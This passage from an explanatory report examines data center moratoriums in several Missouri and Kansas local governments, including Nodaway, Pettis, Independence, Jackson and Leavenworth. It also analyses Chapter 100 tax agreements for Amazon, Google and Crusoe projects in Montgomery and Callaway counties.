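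The company would gain little by starting work in August, because the exemption covers only work done before July 21. Neither grading nor pouring a foundation would qualify. The company would also need the landowner's permission to work on property it had not bought. Opponents still had reason to ask, since a cleared and leveled site would suggest that the company expected to win.

### The draft agreement

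When the commissioners voted, Scott Walk said he did not know whether the moratorium was right or wrong, but thought the county was entitled to answers. Walker said that as far as he knew the data center had no occupant yet, and that he would insist on one during the six months. A developer without a tenant may be unable to tell the county what equipment it will install or whether the project will go ahead. Walker also expected the company to ask for a Chapter 100 agreement, but said the commissioners had taken no position on one.

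The order lets them negotiate while construction is on hold, and Scale Microgrids submitted a draft development agreement. Opponents asked for a copy on August 6. Commissioner Chris Burns described it as a starting point and said he had highlighted his whole page in yellow for changes. Walk said it "had so few details that I was stunned," according to Oliver (2026), in *Nodaway County commissioners tell data center opponents a development agreement...*

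When opponents pressed for the document, Walk said he wanted to talk to the county's attorney first. The commissioners had planned to do that the previous Thursday, but only Burns attended, so they lacked a quorum. Two weeks into the six-month pause, the commissioners had almost nothing from the company to evaluate.

An agreement could nevertheless give the county more than regulation could. If Scale Microgrids wants a tax reduction, the commissioners can ask for limits on noise and water use in return, and a contract would bind the company however far section 49.650 extends. But an agreement would presumably allow the data center, which many opponents want to stop altogether.

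In October the opposition group Nodaway Says No organized a town hall in Maryville and invited the commissioners, the county assessor and local school and water officials. *'Nodaway Says No' Town Hall to discuss White Cloud Acres Data Center* (Rainwater, 2026) listed a proposed zoning plan for White Cloud Township among the topics. If only the township's residents voted on the plan, people near the site could adopt zoning without persuading voters in Maryville. Web searches found no report that the township had adopted the plan, that the county had signed an agreement or extended the moratorium, or that anyone had sued over it.

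### How the Pettis County moratorium compares

| | Webster County | Nodaway County | Pettis County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six months, to about December 16, 2026 | Six months, to January 21, 2027, with up to six more if extended | Until the commission has the studies it finds necessary |
| Scope | Data centers, solar, wind and battery storage on unincorporated land | Data centers above a size or power threshold, and facilities serving them, on unincorporated land | Data center development "in the county"; no definition found |
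| Existing projects | Leaves alone the project already under construction | Exempts existing data centers and those with physical construction under way | Unknown |
| Work during the pause | Consult experts, lawyers, utilities, emergency services and residents | Research local impacts, consider regulations and negotiate agreements | An economic study, an environmental study, or both |

Nodaway County's extension rule would be the easiest part for Pettis County to copy. It lets commissioners take more time, but only after they explain in public why they need it. Landowners also know when to attend and object. The Pettis County moratorium, as Shiner described it, sets no date by which commissioners must give such an explanation.

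The Pettis County commissioners set themselves a more definite task than those in Webster or Nodaway County. Their moratorium is supposed to end with at least one completed study that residents could read and a developer could dispute. Webster County's commissioners can finish their six months with only emails and a video from McDonald County. Nodaway County's must research the effects of data centers, but the order does not require a written report, and the moratorium will expire even if the research produces no findings.

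An exemption for existing projects matters only if a company had started building in Pettis County before October 15. That company would have the best case against the county if the order had no exemption. An exemption like Nodaway County's would not help a developer that had only bought land or drawn up plans, and the commissioners could delay its project without a special rule.

A study is also easier when there is a project to examine. In Nodaway County, the developer paid for the water study and supplied a location, a power plant design and a daily water request, however incomplete. If no company has approached Pettis County, the county will probably have to pay for its own studies, and the consultants will have to guess a data center's size.

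## What pauses have led to: Independence, Jackson County and Leavenworth County

Local governments usually describe a data center moratorium as time to write rules. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026), moratoriums typically last 45 days to one year, while planning commissions draft standards on issues such as setbacks, generator noise and the cost of grid improvements. Webster and Nodaway counties are still in their first six months, so it is too early to judge the results there. Three governments in the Kansas City region are further along. Independence, Missouri, adopted new zoning rules about halfway through its pause. Jackson County, which includes Independence, has about two weeks left in its pause, and web searches found no new rules there. Leavenworth County, Kansas, let its pause expire in August with no rules ready, then voted a week later to reconsider.

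### The Nebius deal

Independence is a city of about 120,000 people just east of Kansas City. Nebius, a Netherlands-based company that builds and runs AI data centers, bought nearly 400 acres in the city's EastGate industrial park. Its campus there will need at least 800 MW, according to the city's *Data Center FAQs*. A private company plans to supply the power from the site of a retired city plant, starting with 250 MW in October 2027 and reaching about 1,100 MW by the end of 2029.

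The city council had little control over whether Nebius could build. The City of Independence's *An Ordinance Amending the Unified Development Ordinance* (2024) sets out the city code's distinction between uses permitted "as of right," which an owner may build after meeting the published standards, and special uses, which need individual approval. The council passed the ordinance in May 2024, after the planning commission recommended it 5–0, to change how the code treats data centers in one type of industrial district. When Nebius arrived, data centers were already an allowed use at EastGate, so the company needed no rezoning, and city staff could review its site plans and building permits without a council vote.

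Nebius did need the council's approval for a tax discount. On March 2, 2026, after meeting for more than five and a half hours, members voted 5–2 for a Chapter 100 agreement. KCUR's *Independence gives billions in tax breaks for a massive data center* (2026) put the company's saving at $6.26 billion over 20 years. Nebius would pay about $651.5 million in place of roughly $6.9 billion in tax.

Supporters compared the $651.5 million with the $55,000 in tax that the land would produce undeveloped, while opponents compared it with the $6.9 billion. The right comparison depends on what Nebius would have done without the discount, and a company representative told the council that it would probably not continue in Independence without it. Crews were already clearing the site by the time of the vote, which is some evidence that the company was committed, but clearing land costs very little compared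 with building a campus this size.

Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that scrutinizes development subsidies, argued in a letter to the council that the city had enough leverage to get better terms. It suggested a smaller or shorter discount, or taxing some of the equipment. The city valued the land and buildings at $6.6 billion, but the agreement covers up to $150.6 billion in property and equipment over the 20 years, so most of the value is presumably in computers that Nebius will install and replace.

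KCUR (2026) reported before the vote that the campus would have roughly 130 permanent employees. The tax saving is about $48 million per job, so employment can't be the main reason to approve it. Revenue was the stronger argument. The Independence School District, which backed the project, expected more than $463 million over two decades, and the interim city manager estimated that the city would earn another $30 million a year from selling Nebius water, sewer service and electricity.

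### Three council members lose their seats

Opponents tried to force a public vote on the tax breaks, but a Jackson County judge ruled against it. Voters removed two council members who had supported the project, presumably at the city election on April 7, and later recalled a third. That count comes from *Independence Passes Data Center Crackdown* (2026), a Tony's Kansas City blog post quoting the television station KCTV5.

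The third was John Perkins of the First District. Palmer (2026) pointed out in *After voting for Independence data center, council member faces recall election* that he was one of several members who had voted for Nebius but the only one to face a recall. The petition nearly failed because the city clerk could verify only 745 of the 1,104 signatures it needed, but the clerk gave residents ten more days. Voters removed Perkins on September 1 in the city's first recall of a council member, according to Taborda (2026) in *Independence’s AI data center decision cost another council member his seat*.

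None of this stopped Nebius, which had broken ground in May. New council members can vote differently on future projects, but a city can't easily back out of an agreement it has signed.

### What the July pause left out

Brice Stewart, the council member whose district includes the Nebius site, had voted against the tax breaks. At a study session on June 22, he proposed a 180-day moratorium so that staff could review the zoning code. According to Govly's *Study Session 6/22/26* (2026), a summary of the meeting, the main change under discussion was to require a special permit from the council for data centers, which were then allowed as of right. The city therefore had a fairly clear idea of what it wanted before the pause began.

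The council approved the moratorium unanimously on July 6. City staff stopped accepting applications, processing them and issuing permits for new data centers and battery storage facilities. The pause did not apply to projects already submitted or approved, and the City of Independence's *City Council Approves Temporary Moratorium* named Nebius's project as one of these. The moratorium lasts 180 days, until about January 2, 2027, but the council can extend it.

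Opponents called the pause a good start but wished it went further (Palmer, 2026, *‘A good start’*). They objected mainly to Nebius. The Independence G.U.A.R.D. Alliance, a residents' group led by Daniel Moorehead, had wanted to halt Nebius construction as well as future proposals (Ledonne, *Independence residents call for data center moratorium to pause hyperscale AI development*). Speakers at a June 15 council meeting had asked for a one-year moratorium on the tax discount to allow independent environmental and financial reviews. Govly (2026) summarized these requests, as well as complaints that council members had signed non-disclosure agreements.

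The opponents were right that the pause did not stop the project that had caused the dispute. But by July, Nebius had the city's approval and crews at work. If the council had ordered the crews to stop, the company could have made the same sort of claim that Presidio is making about its landfill in Pettis County, with far more money at stake.

Steve Jeffrey, a lawyer who represents data center opponents across Missouri, told residents that a judge could void the approvals if officials had repeatedly broken the Sunshine Law, the state's open-meetings and open-records law. The city says the law allowed it to hold some discussions in private while it negotiated power contracts.

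### The five-megawatt rule

On July 14, eight days into the pause, the planning commission considered draft rules. The draft set different standards for data centers of different sizes and required owners to show they could pay to dismantle a facility when it closed. Commissioners voted 6–2 against recommending it because they wanted more information, and they urged the city to use the pause to get it. Govly's *Planning Commission 7/14/26* (2026) also records residents' doubts that the city had enough staff to enforce the rules.

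By August the draft would have kept large data centers at least 500 feet from homes, schools, hospitals and similar places. Ledonne (2026), in *Independence looks to add more regulations, guidelines for future data center development*, listed several other provisions:

- Facilities should use closed-loop cooling.
- A company that receives local, state or federal incentives must sign a community benefit agreement covering matters such as local hiring and public infrastructure.
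- Neighbors within a mile must receive notice at least 15 days before a required neighborhood meeting.

The 500-foot distance is much shorter than the three miles in Pettis County's landfill order. A circle with a 500-foot radius covers about 18 acres, roughly a thousandth of the area of a circle with a three-mile radius. Independence could apply the 500-foot distance around every home and school and probably still have industrial land left, so it would be much easier to defend than a distance that rules out a whole county.

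Moorehead thought the draft was a big improvement but asked for more time, since January was still far off. The council agreed on August 17 to postpone the vote. City Manager Troy Anderson said the hard question was now whether the city's utilities could keep up with industrial growth, rather than land use. The city could study that question itself because it owns its electric utility. The utility's representatives had already presented capacity forecasts in June. Pettis County's commissioners would have to ask outside utilities and cooperatives for similar figures.

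The council adopted the new rules on October 5 (Palmer, 2026, *Amid moratorium, Independence passes new rules for data center, battery storage zoning*). The vote was 6–0. A company now needs the council's approval to build a "major" data center, one with an electrical load above five megawatts. Members may have changed the other provisions in the August draft before they voted.

The five-megawatt threshold is about as much electricity as 4,000 homes use. It is 20 times the threshold in Nodaway County's moratorium, so an ordinary business with a large server room should easily stay below it. The Nebius campus would use 160 times the threshold, but the rule does not apply to it because the city approved the campus under the old code and construction had started months earlier.

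Under the old code, a company that met the published standards could expect its permits, and opponents had to find some other way to stop it. The new rule requires later proposals for major data centers to win a council vote, and members can presumably demand conditions in exchange for approval. They would still need good reasons to refuse, because the company could sue.

A second project may show how much the council has gained. A company called Patmos plans to spend $107 million converting a warehouse on Little Blue Parkway into a data center. *Patmos Plans Data Center in Independence, Missouri, Amid Moratorium Debate* (Oladimeji, 2026), citing the Kansas City Star, reported that Patmos had been in talks with the warehouse's owner since November 2025. In August, Moorehead warned that the zoning that had let Nebius in would also let Patmos in.

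Patmos stayed on the council's agenda during the moratorium, so residents who thought the city had paused data centers still had to watch for decisions. The council postponed a decision on October 19 (Palmer, 2026, *Independence City Council postpones decision on 2nd data center project*), and on November 16 it delayed a vote on a lease until December (Ledonne, 2026, *Independence neighbors share data center frustration as city delays decision*). The city may have counted Patmos as a project already under review when the pause began, or it may have reasoned that a lease is not one of the permits it had suspended.

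### Jackson County's deadline

Jackson County legislators passed their own 180-day pause on June 22, two weeks before Independence did. The vote was 8–0, with one member excused. *Jackson County Legislature approves 180-day moratorium* (Kaut, 2026) reported that the pause stopped the county from processing land use applications for data centers and battery storage. Jackson County has a charter and zoning, so it had an application process and clear authority to suspend it.

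Manny Abarca, the chairman of the legislature, said residents at a town hall in Independence had made clear they wanted a say before officials made decisions this large. The county could do little for those residents because the Nebius site is inside the city. The pause was more useful for land outside city limits.

The original April proposal was for 120 days. Legislators extended it to 180 to give planning staff, cities and residents longer to evaluate the projects, according to Tony's Kansas City's *Jackson County Moratorium Against Data Centers Moves Forward* (2026), again quoting KCTV5. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in its guidance for local governments that residents need at least 180 days to learn about proposed rules and respond to them.

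Unlike the Pettis County commissioners, Jackson County legislators also decided who would do the work. Ingram's (2026) reported that the county executive and the Public Works department were to review the zoning code and recommend changes, including better public notice. But legislators set a deadline for the pause, so it can expire before Public Works finishes.

Jackson County's pause could soon end without new rules in place. *Jackson County legislators push to establish new data center guardrails* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that legislators held a public forum on October 1, with more than half the pause gone, and were still pushing for new limits. Web searches in early December found neither an extension nor a new section of the county code. If the ordinance took effect on the day of the vote, the pause ends around December 19. The legislature passed it at a Monday meeting, and only two Mondays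 remain before then.

If the pause ends a few weeks before new rules take effect, a developer with an application ready could file it immediately and argue that the county must judge it under the old code. The gap might do no harm if no developer has prepared in advance, since a large application takes time to put together.

### Leavenworth County's 90 days

Leavenworth County, Kansas, is northwest of Kansas City. Its dispute concerns Project Bluestem, a data center proposed for more than 1,000 acres of ranch land south of the small city of Tonganoxie. The developer, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, has discussed using about 600 megawatts of power, and possibly as much as 1,200. In April its chief development officer said the company would not be sure of the figure until the electric utility confirmed it.

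Leavenworth County adopted a 90-day moratorium on data center applications in unincorporated areas, due to end in early August. On August 5, Commissioner Mike Stieben proposed extending it through January 31, 2027. Three of the county's five commissioners, including Stieben, leave office in January, and he wanted their successors to make the decision. The commission rejected the extension 3–2. Linenberger (2026) wrote in *Leavenworth County Commission lifts moratorium on data center by 3-2 vote* that the vote was "paving the way" for the data center.

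That probably overstates it. A week later, planning board members noted that nobody had filed an application, and the developer would presumably need county approval to put a data center on a ranch. The vote did mean Cloverleaf could apply at any time, before the county had written rules for such a project.

On August 12 Stieben tried again, and commissioners agreed 4–1 to revisit a moratorium. Two members who had opposed the extension switched sides. One of them, Jeff Culbertson, had said he was open to another vote because a colleague, Vanessa Reid, had joined the first meeting remotely. Reid attended the second meeting and voted no. The vote only reopened the question, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Leavenworth Co. officials reverse course, slow down on data center* (2026). Web searches found no report of a later decision.

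The same evening, the county's planning board voted 8–1 to delay its recommendations on data center rules until it had met jointly with the commissioners. The 90 days had therefore run out before the board agreed on what to recommend. The Independence council went from a moratorium to finished rules in 91 days, but it had identified the main change in advance and had a draft within about a week. Leavenworth County might have needed another three months to reach the point where Independence started.

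The Leavenworth County case is little help in deciding whether Pettis County's moratorium is legal, because Kansas gives its counties general home rule powers and lets them adopt zoning without a public vote. Missouri commissioners have to find authority for a moratorium in the state statutes. The scheduling problem would be the same in either state, though.

### If Pettis County finishes its studies first

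The Independence rules work because the city already had a zoning code, so the council could require a vote on a use that the code had allowed as of right. A county without zoning has no code to amend, and nearly every lawful use there is in effect allowed as of right. If Pettis County has no zoning, it is about where Independence was when Nebius arrived, but it can't use the simplest fix, which is to amend the code.

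This makes the condition for ending the Pettis County moratorium risky. Shiner reported that the pause lasts until the studies are done, but did not mention any requirement to adopt rules first. If the commissioners hired a consultant early in 2027 and received a report that autumn, the moratorium would end before they had adopted any limit on noise or water use, even though the report might give them good evidence for one. A developer could then start building while the commissioners were still working out how to respond.

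The commissioners could delay the end of the moratorium by deciding that a second study is necessary, but a judge might see that as an excuse. It would be safer to prepare the rules while the consultants are working. If the commissioners want zoning, they would need to ask voters, perhaps in April 2027, well before the report is due.

Staff time is another constraint. Independence had planners to write a draft and a planning commission to criticize it, and the council still postponed its vote in August. Pettis County's three commissioners handle road contracts and the employee handbook themselves, and if the county has no zoning, it probably has no planning commission. A consultant can measure noise or estimate tax revenue, but someone at the county has to turn the results into rules and enforce them.

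An open-ended pause does have an advantage, because it can't expire when a department is late or a commissioner attends a meeting by video. It also won't need a new vote when the winner of November's election for presiding commissioner takes office in January. Leavenworth County's moratorium was due to expire about five months before three new commissioners took office, and Stieben could not get enough votes to keep it in place until they arrived.

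The drawback is that the Pettis County commissioners may never have to vote on data centers again. In Leavenworth County, the deadline forced commissioners to take a public position twice in eight days, and residents could see who had changed sides. After what happened to Perkins in Independence, elected officials have good reason to avoid such a vote, and they can easily do so by leaving a study unfinished.

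Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if governments spend the time gathering data and sharing information with residents. Pettis County's promise of a study fits that advice better than Leavenworth County's 90 days did, if the commissioners order one. They could make a study more likely by setting dates for public progress reports, where they would have to name the consultant, give the expected completion date and explain the rules they were preparing. Missing a date would embarrass the commissioners but would not end the moratorium.

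## Counties that approved data centers: Montgomery and Callaway

On December 1, 2026, less than seven weeks after the Pettis County vote, Callaway County commissioners approved a tax discount for a proposed AI data center. Commissioners in neighboring Montgomery County had already approved discounts for Amazon and Google, both of which are building near New Florence, a town of fewer than 700 people. The two counties lie along Interstate 70 between Columbia and St. Louis. Montgomery County's officials argue that a data center can pay for schools and roads even after a large discount, and have published enough figures to test that claim.

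### How a Chapter 100 agreement works

All three discounts use Chapter 100 agreements, as the Nebius deal in Independence did. One of the clearest explanations of how they work comes from a much smaller project, a $38 million bakery-mix plant in Moberly, north of Columbia. Gilmore & Bell, the law firm that also analyzed Amazon's deal, wrote the City of Moberly's *Plan for an Industrial Development Project and Cost/Benefit Analysis*. The steps are:

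1. The county or city draws up a plan that includes a cost-benefit analysis. The Missouri Statutes' *Mo. Rev. Stat. § 100.059* (2026) require it to notify school, ambulance and fire districts at least 20 days before approving the plan. The bonds do not need voters' approval.
2. The county issues bonds up to a set limit. In Moberly, the company buys them itself.
3. The company spends the bond money on the project and transfers legal title to the county.
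4. The county leases the property back for rent that covers the bond payments. A company that owns the bonds is in effect paying rent to itself.
5. While the county holds title, the property is exempt from property tax. The company makes whatever payments in lieu of taxes the two sides have negotiated.
6. The company can buy the property back for a token sum, after which it owes ordinary tax.

The bonds are not a debt of the county or the state, and bondholders can collect only from the rent. If the project fails, the company loses its own money. It also typically has to insure and maintain the property and cover any liability the county incurs as owner. The county risks giving up tax it could have collected, or spending money on roads and services for a project that turns out smaller than promised.

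The two sides also choose which taxes to reduce. Real property is land and buildings, and personal property is movable equipment, mostly servers in a data center. Moberly's agreement covers both. For ten years the bakery company will pay $58,734 a year, equal to the site's 2024 tax, and nothing on its equipment. Montgomery County's agreements reduce only the tax on personal property. The county divides the payments among local taxing districts in the same proportions as ordinary property tax, so most of the money goes to schools. Ambulance and fire districts can insist on the full amount they would have collected without the agreements.

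To calculate the tax on equipment, an assessor starts with its cost, subtracts depreciation and takes a third of the result. The owner pays each district's rate per $100 of that assessed value. Suppose a company in the Montgomery County R-2 School District, where the rate is $3.9745, buys $100 million of servers. If the assessor depreciates them over five years, as is usual for computers, they are valued at 85% of cost in the first year, and the company owes the schools about $1.1 million. By the fifth year they are valued at 10% of cost, and the company owes about $132,000. Any forecast of revenue over 25 years therefore depends heavily on how often the company replaces its servers.

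### Amazon's agreement

The Missouri Department of Economic Development first approached Montgomery County about large industrial projects a couple of years before Amazon's plans became public. It later gave the county a $5 million federal pandemic recovery grant to prepare a 5,000-acre site along the interstate. Missourinet's *Montgomery County Missouri could become a hub for Amazon and high tech* (2026) quotes Commissioner Doug Lensing calling the location "just a perfect fit." The site has a railroad, two highways, two high-pressure gas lines and a major electrical substation.

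Amazon's campus would cover about 900 acres north of the interstate. Hundreds of residents attended a town hall on December 8, 2025, but most of their questions went unanswered. Officials did not have exact figures for power or water use, according to ABC 17 News. Ten days later, in a packed courtroom, the commissioners unanimously approved a framework for the tax discount. KBIA's *Montgomery County Commission approves Amazon data center tax incentive framework* reported that the vote did not authorize construction, which still required building permits.

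The plan allows for four to 17 buildings, with an investment of at least $8.5 billion. Amazon pays full tax on its land and buildings. For its equipment, ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commission approves framework for Amazon tax incentives* (2025) gives this schedule:

| Years | Amazon's payment in place of personal property tax |
|---|---|
| 2028–2032 | $3 million a year |
| 2033–2042 | 5% of the tax otherwise due |
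| 2043–2052 | 25% of the tax otherwise due |

Amazon also agreed to pay the county $1.5 million in each of 2026 and 2027, partly for a new 911 system. It must create and keep at least 150 full-time jobs paying about $85,000 on average, or risk losing the discount. Amazon promised more when it formally announced the project in 2026. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County* put the investment at $10 billion and the jobs at 400. But the discount depends on the 150 jobs in the agreement, so the county probably has no remedy if Amazon creates only 150.

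### What the agreement costs, and compared with what

The county's projections for Amazon show how much the agreement would reduce the company's taxes. The figures below come from Gray's St. Louis Post-Dispatch article *Billion-dollar tax break for Amazon?*, which is based on documents from a lawsuit against the project. Adding these figures gives the totals and the tax due without an agreement.

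| Over the 25-year lease | Smallest campus | Largest campus |
|---|---|---|
| Personal property tax due without an agreement | $319 million | $1,291 million |
| Payments in lieu of that tax | $75 million | $309 million |
| Tax Amazon saves | $244 million | $982 million |
| Real property tax, due either way | $327 million | $1,554 million |
| Total paid without an agreement | $646 million | $2,845 million |
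| Total paid with the agreement | $402 million | $1,863 million |

For the smallest campus, Amazon would pay $402 million instead of $646 million, a discount of 38%. Quinn (2026) reported in *Google data center plan raises tax, transparency questions in rural Missouri* that Amazon would pay less than half of what it would otherwise owe. That is true of the equipment tax, of which Amazon would pay about 24%, but not of its whole tax bill.

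The county lost $244 million only if Amazon would have built the same campus without the agreement. If Amazon would have gone elsewhere, local governments gained nearly all of the $402 million, because the land produced very little tax before. The Missouri Times' *AWS new facilities near New Florence will double tax revenue* put the existing tax at about $8,000 a year, or $200,000 over 25 years.

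The commissioners couldn't know whether Amazon would have come without the agreement. On the county's figures, approving it brings in more on average than refusing it if the chance that Amazon would have come anyway is below about 62%, or about 65% for the largest campus. By this test, the commissioners could vote yes even if they thought Amazon was slightly more likely than not to come anyway.

The test makes the agreement look better than it is, though, because it counts a dollar paid in 2050 the same as a dollar paid in 2028 and leaves out what the campus will cost the county. It also compares this discount only with no discount. Amazon might have refused to pay full tax but accepted a smaller reduction, in which case the county gave up more money than it needed to, even if the company would have left without a discount.

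Montgomery County had some room to bargain. A local development group advertises that the county has the largest electrical substation in Missouri, and few rural sites also have a railroad and an interstate. But Amazon had alternatives, since developers had recently pitched about a dozen large data centers to local governments in the St. Louis region. A few months later, the county reached an agreement with Google for land across the highway, which is the best evidence that Amazon would have paid more.

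### Google's agreement

Google announced a $15 billion data center on May 20, 2026, at an event with Governor Mike Kehoe in High Hill. Area Development's *Google Plans Montgomery County, Missouri, Data Center Operations* (2026) describes two buildings on about 934 acres. On June 8, the Montgomery County commissioners voted 3–0 to approve a tax discount for the project. Presiding Commissioner Ryan Poston confirmed the count to Shiner (2026) for *Montgomery County Commission approves tax breaks for Google’s data center*.

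The agreement lets the county issue up to $100 billion in bonds, which the county does not have to repay. The limit, roughly 9,000 times the county's annual budget of $11 million, is so high because it covers equipment that Google may buy over decades.

News reports differ on the value of that equipment. ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commissioner defends Google data center amid pushback, concerns* (2026) put it at $56 billion to $87.5 billion between 2026 and 2029, followed by replacements worth $3.5 billion to $7 billion each. KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* gave $24.5 billion for those first years and treated $87.5 billion as the total for the life of the project. KBIA is probably right, because $24.5 billion plus nine replacements comes to exactly $56 billion if each is worth $3.5 billion, and $87.5 billion if each is worth $7 billion.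 Google also plans about $13.4 billion in buildings and other real property, on which it will pay full tax.

From 2028 to 2052, Google will pay most taxing districts 30% of the personal property tax it would otherwise owe, and will pay the ambulance and fire districts 100%. The county projects that Google will pay between $1.05 billion and $1.42 billion and save between $1.6 billion and $2.2 billion. Google's payments therefore come to about 39% of the full tax on its equipment, compared with Amazon's 24%.

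Amazon got better terms than Google, and it negotiated first, with a county that had never done a deal this large. That makes it harder to believe that Amazon's discount was the smallest the county could have offered, though the comparison isn't perfect because Google may have valued the site more or had fewer alternatives.

The Montgomery County R-2 School District would receive most of Google's payments, $551 million to $744 million in total, or $22 million to $30 million in an average year. Its annual budget is now $16 million. Because the payments equal 30% of the tax Google would otherwise owe, the district would also bear most of the lost revenue, roughly $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion.

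Employment is a weaker reason for the agreement. To keep the discount, Google must maintain at least 75 well-paid jobs in each building. Poston, citing a Google representative, expects about 300 jobs in all, while Kehoe has said about 200. Even with 300 jobs, the tax saving is at least $5 million per job. That is far less than the $48 million per job in Independence, but still many times what the county could recover from the workers' own taxes.

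Google also promised yearly payments for community projects. ABC 17 News reported $5 million a year, while Quinn reported $10 million. Both reported that 80% is for use across the county and the rest will be split equally among two small towns and two school districts. The figures may differ because Google will pay $5 million for each of its two buildings. The difference adds up to $100 million over 20 years, so residents could check the signed agreement for the correct amount.

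### The trade Poston says he made

Poston defends the Google agreement mainly by arguing that the county could have done worse. The site lies in an enhanced enterprise zone, a state-authorized area where companies can receive discounts on real property tax. He told KBIA that Google could have had all its real property tax waived under that program. The commissioners instead got Google to pay that tax in full in exchange for the 70% discount on equipment.

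Amazon's figures suggest that this was a good trade. On the smallest campus, real property tax is $327 million and the equipment discount is $244 million. On the largest, real property tax exceeds the discount by more than $570 million. Buildings also hold their taxable value much longer than servers do, so the revenue from them is more dependable.

However, the comparison is useful only if Google could have claimed the waiver without the commissioners' consent. If the commissioners could have refused it, they were comparing their deal with a bad offer they did not have to make. Poston's account, as KBIA reported it, does not settle whether they could have refused, and a county considering such a zone should ask its lawyer first.

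Avery Frank, a policy analyst at the Show-Me Institute, a free-market think tank in Missouri, makes the strongest case against generous tax discounts. He does not oppose data centers, but he told ABC 17 News that they bring few jobs and little other development, so tax revenue is a community's main benefit. A county that gives up that revenue is left with a large building that many residents resent. By that standard, Montgomery County's agreements are defensible because both companies pay full tax on real property, but the 95% discount on Amazon's equipment from 2033 to 2042 is hard to justify.

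Besides property tax, local governments can lose sales tax revenue when a state exempts data centers from it, according to the Missouri Budget Project's *Data centers without guardrails can cost state and local governments billions*. Georgia's sales tax exemptions will cost 664% more in fiscal year 2026 than officials first projected. That figure does not predict what a property tax agreement will cost Montgomery County, but it is a good reason to distrust early estimates of what these discounts cost.

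Montgomery County's own estimates come from documents with a narrow purpose. In Moberly, Gilmore & Bell calculated the effect on property taxes but did not try to measure the overall economic impact. It also said it had not independently verified information from the company and the city. If the Montgomery County analyses follow the same pattern, the "cost" in them is mostly forgone tax, not new expenses such as road repairs or extra deputies.

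### What residents objected to

At a meeting in May, residents demanded to know why the county had never held a public vote on the data centers. "That's not how this works," Poston replied, according to Quinn. The law does not require a public vote on Chapter 100 bonds, but his answer would not reassure anyone who thought the commissioners had already decided.

Secrecy was a related complaint. Each commissioner signed a nondisclosure agreement in July 2025. Poston says these agreements protected landowners involved in moving a road and had nothing to do with Amazon or Google. In February 2026, a group called Preserve Montgomery County sued to void the approval of Amazon's project, alleging that officials had violated the Sunshine Law. The case was still pending in June, and Amazon's construction was under way by October.

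Farmers also opposed losing the land. Avery Ridgely, whose grandparents farm near the Amazon site, told the commissioners that 5,000 acres of productive soil was too much to give up for industry. Poston answered that the data centers would sit along the interstate, away from the middle of the community. He also said the county had lost 1,000 residents since he became a commissioner. Keeping the land in crops had not stopped that decline, though a few hundred data center jobs probably would not reverse it. Jeff Myers, the area's state representative, told Quinn that most of his constituents would still need to commute toward St. Louis for work, but he supports the projects because schools and fire departments could use the new revenue to lower everyone else's property tax.

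Amazon told the commissioners that all 17 buildings together would use about 50 million gallons of water a year from its own wells, or about 137,000 gallons a day. That is somewhat more than the amount requested for the proposed data center in Nodaway County. In a letter Amazon supplied, an engineering firm concluded that the aquifer refills quickly enough. Poston added that household wells draw from different depths. Both claims may be correct, but residents with wells would reasonably want to hear them from someone Amazon had not chosen.

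Amazon's developer, NorthPoint Development, signed a separate agreement to pay for road improvements and a railroad crossing. In return, the county promised not to change or add zoning, permitting, road or noise rules for the project after issuing the first construction permit. If the noise is worse than expected, the commissioners cannot tighten the limit for Amazon. A county like Pettis, which may have no zoning or noise rules for data centers, could sign a similar clause and then be unable to introduce any for the project it covers.

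On October 22, a week after the Pettis County moratorium, an Amazon representative told Montgomery County commissioners that the company wanted up to 15 more buildings on up to 890 acres at a separate site, according to *Amazon plans to expand Montgomery County data center sites* (Houston, 2026). If Amazon asks for another discount, the commissioners will be in a much stronger position than in 2025 because they can point to Google's terms and the money Amazon has already spent nearby.

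### Crusoe in Callaway County

Callaway County's project is smaller, and the county's commissioners had less control over it. Crusoe, a Denver company that builds data centers for AI, proposed a facility of about 800,000 square feet in the northern part of the county. In June 2026, Commissioner Christopher Scott told ABC 17 News that Crusoe would buy the land in a private transaction and that it was not his place to disclose the location. The county has no zoning, so the project would not have a rezoning hearing.

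The company and the county Chamber of Commerce hosted an open house in Kingdom City on July 14, where the company presented its plans (Kaminski, 2026, *AI infrastructure company unveils plans for Callaway County data center*). Baxtel's industry directory entry, *Crusoe*, states that the data center would draw power from the grid through Callaway Electric Cooperative and that Crusoe would pay for the necessary upgrades. The data center's closed-loop cooling system would rely on air, which should keep water use low.

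The project quickly led to an argument about zoning. Andre (2026), in *Callaway County commissioner candidates weigh in on possible planning and zoning changes*, reported in July that it was already an issue in the race for presiding commissioner. Kehoe and other state leaders supported the data center. Opponents saw zoning as a way for the county to refuse the next one. But zoning would also require many rural landowners to ask permission for things they can now do freely, and disliking one data center may not be enough to make them support it.

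Zoning was unlikely to stop Crusoe, because the company could start building long before Callaway County had any rules to apply. The county could still use the zoning process to prepare for later projects, as Independence did after the Nebius project.

On the evening of November 30, a residents' group called Protect Callaway County held a forum where people could question the commissioners about their agreements with Crusoe (Berlin, 2026, *'The wild, wild west'*). Organizers collected the questions on cards. The commissioners approved the Chapter 100 agreement the next day, so residents had only hours to use what they learned to influence its terms.

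Under the agreement, Crusoe will not pay personal property tax. It will instead make payments toward public services such as health care, law enforcement and utilities, according to Higgins (2026) in *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center*. To judge whether that is a good deal, residents would need to compare the payments with the tax on the equipment, as with Amazon, and see how much of the money reaches the schools, which would normally receive the largest share of that tax.

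### Why refusing an agreement is not a ban

If the Callaway County commissioners had voted no on December 1, Crusoe could still have built the data center, but it would have had to pay the full property tax. Refusing an agreement makes building more expensive, and whether that stops the project depends on how much the company wants the site.

Commissioners in Leon County, Texas, made the opposite choice about the same company, rejecting Crusoe's initial application for a tax break in July (Graves, 2026, *Leon County commissioners reject initial tax break application for Crusoe Technologies*). Texas counties generally have no zoning power either, so a tax vote is also one of their few ways to influence a private project.

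If a county refuses a tax discount and the company builds anyway, local governments collect the full tax. If the company leaves, they collect almost nothing, which is the worst outcome for a county that mainly wants revenue. Residents who want no data center at all would prefer that the company leave, and the worst outcome for them is that it builds without having promised the county anything. In a county without zoning, opponents who defeat a tax discount may therefore also lose their best chance to limit noise or water use.

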